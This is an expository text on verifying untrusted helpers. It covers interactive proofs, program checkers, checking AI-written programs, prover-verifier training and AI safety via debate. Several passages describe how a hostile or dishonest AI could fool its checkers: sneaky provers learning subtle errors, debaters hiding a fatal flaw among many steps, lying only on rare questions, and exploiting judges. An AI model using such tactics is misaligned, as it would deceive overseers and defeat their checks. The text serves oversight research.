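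For repeated goals, Theorem 4.26 shows why a designer who wants only to overcome misunderstandings among helpful machines must also prepare for sabotage. Suppose that an indicator is strongly safe with every helper that some longer-winded version of the user (one that puts filler in front of each of its messages) could work with. Then the indicator is strongly safe with every helper, although the limit on its probability of missing a failure rises from ε to 2ε.

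The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the indicator is safe with all these helpful helpers, but some hostile helper H makes it miss failures with probability above 2ε. The aim is to build a helper that treats the user exactly as H does but counts as helpful.

Because strong safety has a deadline, a deception becomes visible within a finite part of the exchange. The indicator stays positive up to the deadline, but the task then fails, more often than the definition allows. This failure usually shows within some fixed number of rounds, and the user's messages in those rounds seldom exceed some fixed length, say 200 bits. Excluding the rare runs that exceed either limit lowers the probability of a successful deception somewhat, but it stays above ε if the limits are large enough.

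Now take any helper S with which the user does achieve the goal, and combine it with H. The *hybrid* handles each message according to its length:

| Message | What the hybrid does |
|---|---|
| 200 bits or shorter | Responds as the hostile helper H would |
| Longer than 200 bits | Removes the first 201 bits, passes the rest to the good helper S and responds as S would |

The hybrid is helpful. If a user follows the original strategy but puts 201 bits of filler in front of each message, every message will exceed 200 bits. The hybrid removes the filler, so S receives exactly what it would have received from the original user, and the user achieves the goal just as it would with S alone.

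The original user does not add the filler, so its messages are short and it deals with H throughout the part of the interaction that matters. Its record is therefore the same as it would be with H. The indicator depends only on this record, so it gives the same false reassurance with probability above ε. But the hybrid is a helpful helper, and the indicator was supposed to be safe with helpful helpers. This contradiction shows that no such H can exist.

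The proof doubles ε to leave room for the runs it sets aside. The doubling does not measure any real advantage for hostile helpers. If we watch for longer and allow longer messages, we can make the share of runs set aside as small as we like, and the same argument then works with a smaller factor.

The result depends on defining a helper as "helpful" if *some* user can achieve the goal with it. This definition doesn't require goodwill, so the helper can treat every other user as badly as it likes. The hybrid, for example, serves users who add the filler and deceives the rest. The password-protected helper is a milder case, since it only ignores users who don't know the password.

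Recommendations from other users are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. A customer whose software adds a long header to each message would truthfully report excellent service from the hybrid. That report proves the helper is helpful in the theory's sense, but gives no information about how it treats a customer whose messages are short.

Juba concludes that making a system compatible with a sufficiently varied population of helpers leads to the methods of cryptography, even when security is not the goal. His example is software for sending data over networks that can repair itself when it encounters an unfamiliar version of a protocol. The feedback it needs turned out to be available from IPsec, an optional extension of the internet protocol with security features designed to protect against attackers.

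### How far the result reaches

The proof needs two conditions, and an indicator that lacks either may escape the conclusion. First, the indicator must be strongly safe. Under weak safety, the warning may come at any time, so a missed failure may not show in any finite part of the run. Second, the length of the user's messages must stay bounded. If they grow without limit over an endless run, no cut-off length separates them from messages with filler. The always-positive indicator of Proposition 4.5 escapes the conclusion, since it also reads positive with a helper that does nothing.

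This doesn't help much, because a designer who needs a useful check will usually want a deadline for warnings, and will therefore want strong safety or its one-shot counterpart.

The class of helpers must also contain the hybrids. An office with three printers of known make can leave hybrids out if it knows that none of the three changes its behaviour with the length of the file header. If it also knows that all three report an empty tray, a completion notice can be a safe indicator for these printers, even though a hostile device could forge one. Theorem 4.26 shows that this indicator is safe only as long as these facts about the printers hold, not that the office is mistaken to use it.

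Some assumptions make the right strategy easier to find without improving safety. Juba and Vempala shorten the search by assuming that a simple strategy will work, but their users still depend on an indicator that is safe with the helper at hand. Assuming that the helper's designers had a familiar population in mind also shortens the search, but doesn't make a bad result easier to detect.

Restrictions on what a helper can do are more useful. Goldreich and colleagues consider *memoryless* helpers, which answer each message without regard to earlier ones. For certain computational problems, a user can check such a helper's answer with a *program checker*, a procedure that asks the same helper further questions and compares the replies. The resulting indicator is safe with every memoryless helper, including those that give wrong answers on purpose. It may not be safe with a helper that has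 a memory, but if the user can reset the helper before each question, the same check works with a much wider range of helpers.

But requiring helpers to be memoryless removes only one means of deception. The hybrid construction still works, because a hybrid of a memoryless hostile helper and a memoryless good one chooses between them by looking only at the length of the current message, so it needs no memory either. An indicator that is strongly safe with every helpful memoryless helper must therefore also be safe with every hostile memoryless one. This is an inference from the proof, and it agrees with the example of program checkers, which are safe against deliberate errors as well as accidental ones.

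A designer who narrows the class of helpers has to justify the restriction with outside evidence about how the helper works, who controls it, or what a reset erases. For instance, a helper is not memoryless if a reset clears its working memory but leaves its notes on a shared disk. The user's record of the exchange is not enough, because it would be the same with the hybrid as with the hostile helper, and it does not show how the helper would have answered a longer message. An indicator that is safe only for a narrow class is therefore as trustworthy as the evidence that the helper belongs to that class. For some tasks, a user can avoid needing this evidence by making the helper prove its answer, which gives an indicator that is safe with every helper.

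## When can a helper be made to prove its answer?

A helper can prove an answer if the user can question it in a way that is very likely to expose a false answer. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The helper makes a claim, the user asks questions that depend partly on coin tosses, and the user then accepts or rejects the claim. The user's part must take only polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the original question, but the helper may have to do far more work.

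Two properties define an interactive proof. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true and the helper follows the prescribed strategy, the user accepts with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the user rejects it with high probability, whatever the helper does and however much computing power it has. These properties correspond to viability and safety, respectively.

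In the simplest case, the helper sends a written proof in a single message, and the user checks it line by line without making any random choices. A user who can also ask questions and make random choices can check claims for which nobody knows a short written proof.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A helper can easily prove that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. Two graphs with 20 points each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. There are much faster methods than trying them all, but no known method takes polynomial time on every pair of graphs.

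With an interactive proof, the user doesn't need such a method. Each round has three steps:

1. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the helper.
3. The helper replies with the graph it thinks the copy came from, and the user compares the reply with the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the copy is isomorphic to only one of them, so a capable helper gives the right reply every time. If they are isomorphic, randomly relabelling either graph is equally likely to produce a given copy. The copy therefore contains no information about the coin, and any reply is right with probability 1/2. A helper that makes a false claim passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

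More computing power or a memory of earlier rounds would not improve these odds, because the user tosses a new coin each time. The helper also cannot pass the test honestly and cheat elsewhere, because it can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

The protocol works only while the user's random choices stay hidden. A helper that saw the coin flip could just repeat the result, and one that saw the relabelling could undo it and recognise the original graph. A predictable random-number generator, or a log file that the helper can read, would therefore make the indicator worthless even if every step of the protocol stayed the same.

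### Proving a count

Other interactive proofs need no secrets, as long as the user tosses its coins after the helper has committed itself. Suppose a helper claims to have counted how many settings of some switches satisfy a condition. If there are two switches, x and y, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the condition is that at least one is on, the right answer is 3. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the count is the sum of this polynomial over the four settings.

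To prove the count, the helper first sends a formula for the sum over y, with x left open. The correct formula is x + 1. The user puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. The user then picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks the helper to justify the formula's value there, which is 6. The helper sends the polynomial with x = 5 and y left open, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the required 6. Finally, the user picks a random number for y, say 7. The helper's formula gives −23, and the user calculates the same value from the original polynomial: 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

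Now suppose the helper claims the count is 4. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. This formula matches the correct one only at x = 0, so at x = 5 the helper has to defend the value 11, although the true value is 6. To do that it has to send another false formula, and in the last step the user computes the true value and sees that the helper's value is wrong. If the user chooses each number from a million options, each false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching the correct one at the chosen number. The user must choose the number after seeing the formula, because a helper that knew the number in advance could design a false formula that is correct there.

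Fifty switches have more than 10¹⁵ settings, but the exchange takes only fifty rounds. More complicated conditions need polynomials of higher degree. Two different polynomials can agree at more points when their degree is higher, so the user draws its numbers from a larger range.

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a theorem that extends this technique to give an interactive proof for every problem in a class called PSPACE. The class contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the calculation takes extremely long. An example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

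### Proofs from a helper that speaks an unknown language

An ordinary interactive proof assumes that the user and the helper agree on what the messages mean. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, drop this assumption. Their user wants a powerful stranger's help with a hard yes-or-no question, but knows neither the stranger's language nor its intentions. They call the stranger helpful if some polynomial-time user can get right answers from it with probability at least 2/3, whatever messages it has received before.

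They prove that for the hardest problems in PSPACE, including Hex, one universal user succeeds with every such helper. These problems are called PSPACE-complete, meaning any other problem in PSPACE can be translated into each of them in polynomial time.

Suppose the user wants to know who wins a given Hex position. The user goes through a list of possible ways to interpret the helper, spending a limited amount of time on each. For each interpretation, it tries to obtain an interactive proof that the first player wins and another that the second player wins.

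The helper may not know about interactive proofs, so the user constructs the honest prover's messages itself, using only the helper's verdicts on Hex positions. This is possible because each bit of the prover's next message answers a question in PSPACE, and Hex is PSPACE-complete, so the user can translate that question into a Hex position. If the user interprets the helper's replies correctly, it gets correct verdicts and the proof of the true claim succeeds. A wrong interpretation garbles the replies and may make the proof fail, but it is very unlikely to prove a false claim. If the proof fails, the user tries the next interpretation. The user may try a vast number of interpretations, so it repeats each proof enough times to keep the overall chance of error negligible.

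The user also works on the question by brute force in the background, in case the helper is useless. This will eventually produce an answer, but it may take exponentially long. Even with a useful helper, the search can be slow, for the same reason that guessing a password is slow.

Goldreich and colleagues turn this procedure into an indicator, which is positive when the proof succeeds. They need an interactive proof for "no" answers as well as for "yes" answers, because the user must be able to confirm either. The indicator is strongly safe with every possible helper, since soundness holds whatever strategy a cheating prover uses. The user relies only on its own coin tosses and calculations, so it does not need to know whether the helper is confused or hostile, how much the helper remembers or how powerful it is.

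This method cannot work for problems outside PSPACE. Juba and Sudan prove that for any such problem, every user that runs in polynomial time fails with at least one helpful helper, provided that the class of helpers includes every efficiently computable translation of each helper's language. The reason comes from the theory of interactive proofs. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work through every possible exchange between the user and a helper, one at a time, and calculate the best chance that any helper has of making the user accept a particular answer. If no helper can make the user accept a false answer, the computer can use this calculation to find the true answer, so the problem must be in PSPACE.

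Juba and Sudan mention virus detection and spam filtering as tasks that may exceed this limit, because their general forms may be unsolvable by any algorithm. A user with such a problem can still get help, but only by having outside evidence about the helper or settling for an easier goal.

### Program checkers and the value of a reset

With a helper that has no memory, a user can go further by using program checkers, which compare the helper's answers to related questions.

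Suppose a helper is meant to multiply every number it receives by the same constant. The user sends two random numbers and then their sum, and checks that the third answer equals the first two added together. A helper with a memory can pass this test every time by giving arbitrary answers to the first two questions and adding them to answer the third. A helper without a memory cannot do this, because it doesn't know which numbers came before. Its answers amount to a fixed table, which passes the test reliably only if nearly every entry is the number received multiplied by a single constant.

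The main difference from the graph protocol is that the questions in the multiplication test are related to one another, so the user is protected only if the helper cannot exploit the relationship. In the graph protocol, a helper could remember everything and still do no better than chance, because each new coin flip was independent of everything it had seen.

This restriction lets the user check harder problems. Goldreich and colleagues note that program checkers exist for the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Chess on boards of any size is one of them if no rule limits the length of the game. EXP contains every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. If every problem with a program checker also had an interactive proof of the kind described above, EXP would be no larger than PSPACE. So it appears that for some problems,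 a user can check a resettable helper but not one that remembers.

The user has to know how to reset the helper. Goldreich and colleagues prove their result for classes in which every helper responds to the same reset command, which the user knows in advance. If each kind of helper had its own command, the user could not be sure that the reset had worked, and its protection would depend on the helper's cooperation.

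### When proving costs more than finding

Interactive proofs are safe with every helper, but an honest helper may need far longer to prove an answer than to find it. Suppose a helper uses a shortcut to discover in one second that no setting of fifty switches satisfies a condition. If the user demands a proof by the counting method, the helper has to produce formulas that sum over all settings of the other switches, with random numbers in place of some of the zeros and ones. The shortcut may not help with this. Computing the sums directly involves more than 10¹⁵ terms, which would take about 13 days at a billion terms per second. If the helper doesn't have that much time, the user rejects a correct answer, which is a missed success.

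Goldreich and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring that anyone who can solve the problem can also act as the honest prover with only polynomial extra work. The graph protocol meets this requirement because a helper that can decide whether two graphs are isomorphic can check whether each copy matches the first graph and reply accordingly. PSPACE-complete problems also meet it, because the prover's work can be translated into instances of the same problem. Goldreich and colleagues think it unlikely that every problem with an interactive proof has one with such an efficient prover, and they doubt it even for problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short written proofs.

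Even for PSPACE-complete problems, a real helper may be unable to do the extra work that a proof requires. Translating the prover's messages into Hex positions can produce boards much larger than the original. A program that plays perfectly only up to a certain board size might therefore find the right answer but be unable to prove it.

Juba and Sudan also consider a helper that is no more powerful than the user but has gathered some useful knowledge. They limit the user's goal to problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that the user can check, and they require the helper to find it for only some questions. The user can then learn to obtain evidence for a useful share of its questions. But if the helper finds no evidence for a question, the user cannot tell whether the answer is "no" or the helper missed the evidence.

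### Checking a program that an untrusted AI wrote

Interactive proofs can also establish facts about a whole program instead of one answer. Suppose a powerful AI system supplies a program f to imitate a human expert who judges whether an action is acceptable. The user can consult the expert while testing f, but not once f is in use. f might agree with the expert on almost every input but give a disastrous answer on one.

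A theorem shows how the AI that wrote f can help to guard against this, even if it is hostile. It treats f and g as functions that take n bits and return one. Both belong to a known class of functions that are quick to compute and have descriptions of n² bits. The dangerous input x* is random, and the user does not know it. While f is in use, the user either accepts or flags its answer on each input. For large enough n, the user can meet two conditions with probability above 98%:

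- If f is identical to g and the AI is honest throughout, the user flags at most 1% of inputs.
- If f is wrong on x*, the user flags x*.

The method has four steps:

1. The user asks the expert about n³ random inputs and records the answers. Any function in the class that agrees with all of them is a *survivor*.
2. The user asks the AI how many survivors there are, and demands an interactive proof of the number. Such a proof exists because a computer could count the survivors with little memory, by testing every description in turn.
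3. For each new input, the user asks the AI whether more than 99% of the survivors agree with f, and demands a proof if the AI says yes.
4. The user flags the input if the AI says no or fails to give a valid proof.

The method works because the random tests eliminate every function that often disagrees with the expert. If a function disagrees with g on at least a fraction 1/n of inputs, it passes all n³ tests with probability at most about e^(−n²). The class contains at most 2^(n²) functions, so it is extremely unlikely that any such function survives. The user doesn't know which survivor is the expert, but on almost every input, at least 99% of the survivors give the expert's answer.

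The random input x* is very likely one of these. If f is wrong there, it disagrees with at least 99% of the survivors, because there are only two possible answers. The AI then has no valid proof that f agrees with them, so the user flags x*. If f is identical to g, an honest AI can give that proof on nearly every input.

The proof in step 3 is simpler than the one in step 2. Suppose there are a million survivors. The user picks a random rule that sorts all functions into 100,000 boxes, chooses a box, and asks the AI for a survivor in that box that agrees with f. If 990,000 survivors agree with f, the average box holds about ten of them, and the AI can find one roughly 90% of the time or more. If only 10,000 agree, at most one box in ten holds any. The user can test the AI's function by running it, and can tell the two cases apart after a few repetitions. The user can also send its random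 rules in advance, so that the AI needs to send only one reply per input.

The theorem is far from a practical safeguard. It assumes that the AI can perform astronomically large calculations, such as counting the survivors, and that it stays available to supply proofs while f is in use. An AI could still hand over a program that is openly useless, although training would presumably discourage this. The expert must also belong to a simple enough class of functions. This may be more realistic for "behaves acceptably" than for all of human values, but nobody has written down such a class.

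The method also requires a lot of testing. In the proof, too many survivors may disagree with the expert on up to 100/n of the inputs. This bound falls to 1% only when n reaches 10,000, and the expert must then answer n³ questions, or a trillion. A sharper analysis might reduce that number.

The most serious limitation is that the dangerous input x* is chosen at random, not by the AI. Most survivors may disagree with the expert on a small share of inputs, and f could be wrong on those inputs without any flag. A random input is seldom one of these, but an AI that could choose x* would look for one. Extending the theorem to several dangerous inputs may be easy, but extending it to inputs chosen by the AI is an open problem.

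### Training models to write checkable solutions

Language models usually write their solutions in ordinary prose, and no one has a sound proof system for prose. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate one by training. They aimed for *legibility*, meaning that a weaker checker accepts a model's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones that look similar.

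The definitions of completeness and soundness come from interactive proofs. Completeness requires a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and always accepted. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family. This provides safety only against that family, a restriction chosen because the user only needs to judge the kind of model it consults. Neural networks don't meet such strict conditions, so the experiments measured how often the verifier was right and how hard it was to fool.

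The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They rewarded one large model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was prompted to be helpful, and with wrong solutions when it was prompted to be sneaky. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers, and then trained the prover against it. In the main experiment, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

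For comparison, the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers. It achieved the highest accuracy, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The prover–verifier game largely avoided this. The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this last gap a "legibility tax". It is another case where making answers checkable puts a burden on an honest helper, here lower accuracy rather than more computation.

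The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. This suggests that a prover trained to fool a small model also learns to fool people, though the evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

The verifiers did become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them with three different reward schemes. After the initial round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all three for the full 8,000 training steps of the attacks. Provers trained with two of the schemes could still fool verifiers a thousandth of their size until round 4. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a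 model similar to itself.

These results cover only a few attacks of limited length, whereas soundness concerns all possible provers. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test for soundness. Their method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and the experiments used easy problems and models that are now several generations old. Iyengar found more recently that automatic checks accept a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models write them, so a verifier that is robust against weaker provers may not be robust against more capable ones.

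### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics, a user can get soundness without training a verifier. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check. A small core program compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if the steps establish the formal statement. Apart from bugs in that program, this indicator is safe with any helper, including a hostile AI system. The user still has to inspect the list of assumptions, because Lean also lets an author introduce a claim as an axiom.

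Requiring a formal proof makes checking less viable because someone has to produce the formal version. In some cases, AI systems can now do this fairly quickly. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

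Many results are still published without formal proofs. Willison (2026) describes a summer release in which OpenAI included Lean versions of its solutions to ten long-standing problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that a model produced when given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The share seems to vary by field. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

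A result without a Lean proof may well be correct, but readers have to check it by older methods. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also corrected fourteen more. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend as saying that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. In the same article, he is concerned about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, which are more than half of the total.

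A valid Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the user wanted. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list counts as sorted, so the helper could give a valid proof for a program that doesn't do the task. To rule this out, the user would also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

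A statement can also be wrong because of the language's conventions. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error. Someone who translates a textbook formula without noticing this may state a different theorem, possibly one that is much easier to prove. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

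The Navier–Stokes result shows another kind of mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution to the problem, so the theorem was not misstated. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reader cannot rely on the Lean certificate to catch a mistake in the paper, because it checks a different argument.

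With formal checking, the user therefore only has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. These may fill a page or two when the proof runs to thousands of lines. The user has even less to check if they write the statement before the helper starts work, since a helper that writes both the statement and the proof can prove something weaker without saying so. Writing the statement first doesn't protect users from their own mistakes, such as forgetting to require that a sorted list contain the same items as the original.

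## Does a second helper make the check safer?

A proof checker needs a formal statement, and for many tasks nobody can write one. Whether a contract protects a client, for example, depends partly on human judgement. For such tasks, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second helper to check the first. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

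The judge's verdict is the indicator. It is viable if a true answer wins when its advocate argues well, and safe if a false answer loses. In an interactive proof, the user can expose a false claim by asking questions, whatever the helper does. In a debate, Bob has to expose Alice's lie, so the check's safety depends on his ability and incentive to do so. Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

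### Following one disputed claim

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are only six. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves | Range Bob disputes |
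|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Fifty halvings would be enough to narrow a range of more than 10¹⁵ numbers to a single number.

Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. The full argument for an answer is a huge tree of claims, objections and replies, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is enough because each debater chooses the branches that help its side most. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

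A single helper can already prove answers to PSPACE problems, so this theorem alone is no reason to add a second. A second helper can help when the task depends on human judgement. Interactive proofs need an exact definition of the problem, such as the polynomial in the switch-counting example, but a person can only give a verdict. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail once a computation includes such verdicts, but competing helpers can still make the computation checkable.

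### An error that neither side can find

To dispute the right half of a range, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always do this. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no hint of where it was.

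They show how to do this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Even if Bob is certain that F is false, he doesn't know which assertion to attack unless he can work out whether A is true. Alice can split each assertion again the same way. After seven rounds she has 128 statements, of which exactly one is false.

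Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of them needed for the conclusion. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Checking a step takes a day, and everyone has only one day. Bob can do no better than pick a step at random, so 99 times out of 100 the step he picks is true and Alice appears to be right.

The judge can't simply distrust arguments of this form, because an honest one may look the same. Suppose all 100 steps are sound and a dishonest Bob insists that there is an error somewhere. The sound argument will pass any check the judge makes, but the flawed one also passes a single random check 99% of the time. If the judge thought the two equally likely beforehand, one successful check raises confidence in the argument from 50% to only 50.3%. After 50 successful checks it is 67%, and reaching 95% takes 95 checks, so the debate saves almost no work. A judge who rejects all such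 arguments to avoid false reassurance will also miss genuine successes.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. If the conclusion above were wrong only when at least 20 of the 100 steps were false, checking ten steps at random would find a false one about 90% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano doubt that many important decisions rest on either kind of argument. An expert's confidence may come from long experience with similar cases, and there may be no chain of steps a layperson could use to check it.

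### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, removes the step-by-step splitting. Alice writes out her complete argument at the start, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step case, Bob gets enough computing power to do all 100 days' work himself. He finds the false step, and the judge still works for only one day.

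Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. They assume that there is a complete argument which a person could check given enough time, and which is short enough for the debaters to write down. They also assume that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step. These assumptions rule out the hidden error by limiting debate to arguments that Bob can search in full. The case of arguments too large for anyone to write out remains unsolved.

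Human verdicts vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one example, the debaters review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate.

This version requires that if the probability of each human verdict moves by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K points, where K is a fixed number. The judge's work grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol, taken literally, calls for some 20 million human judgements on a disputed step, although a version formalised in Lean uses different constants. The proof also treats the distribution of human verdicts as the truth, so it doesn't cover people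 who are consistently wrong about certain questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave these systematic errors as an open problem.

### Asking how likely each step is

Prover–estimator debate goes back to splitting claims, but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gets a reward proportional to his error if she has the direction right, and a penalty if she has it wrong.

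In the 100-step case, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for every step is then 99%, but his estimate for the conclusion, which needs all 100, is zero. Alice doesn't know which step is false. That ignorance protected her earlier, but now it prevents her from gaining by challenging Bob's estimates. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

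This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage. If all 100 steps are true and Bob gives the same figures, she can prove him wrong about any step, but only by 0.01. The protocol compensates by making rewards larger in later rounds, but this is enough only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the 100-step chain, a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. But if two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do would fail only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were overturned, so ρ is only 4.

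For an argument with d levels of splitting, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With one level, this minimum is 1/16 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 100. A protocol set up for stable arguments will reject a true conclusion if the prover can find only fragile arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that stability matters only for viability. An honest estimator can still limit a dishonest prover's payoff when the argument is unstable.

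The safety guarantee has limits. Bob's work grows only moderately with Alice's, but the bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to split a 100-step argument a few pieces at a time. The guarantee is also an average over the questions asked, so a prover that lies only on very rare questions loses little reward. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a subtle error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

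Both theorems are about which strategies win. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this literature ignores how a model would learn the correct answers.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the first experiment, in 2018, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. Later studies with text gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent advantage when nothing was hidden from the judge.

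Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a correct general belief about their topic, and half with a mistaken one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions.

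Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with the single adviser did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). People can therefore learn something from two opposed advocates that they don't learn from one. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so even this is far from a safe indicator. Keeping only the most confident verdicts raised accuracy to 75%, but that meant discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

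AI judges gained less from debate, which matters for any plan to automate the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that used debate to train models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than a standard method did. Wells and colleagues found that debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

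In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second model agree or disagree with the first instead of assigning sides. One model proposed a solution, a critic assessed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers, and the judge could see everything. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed.

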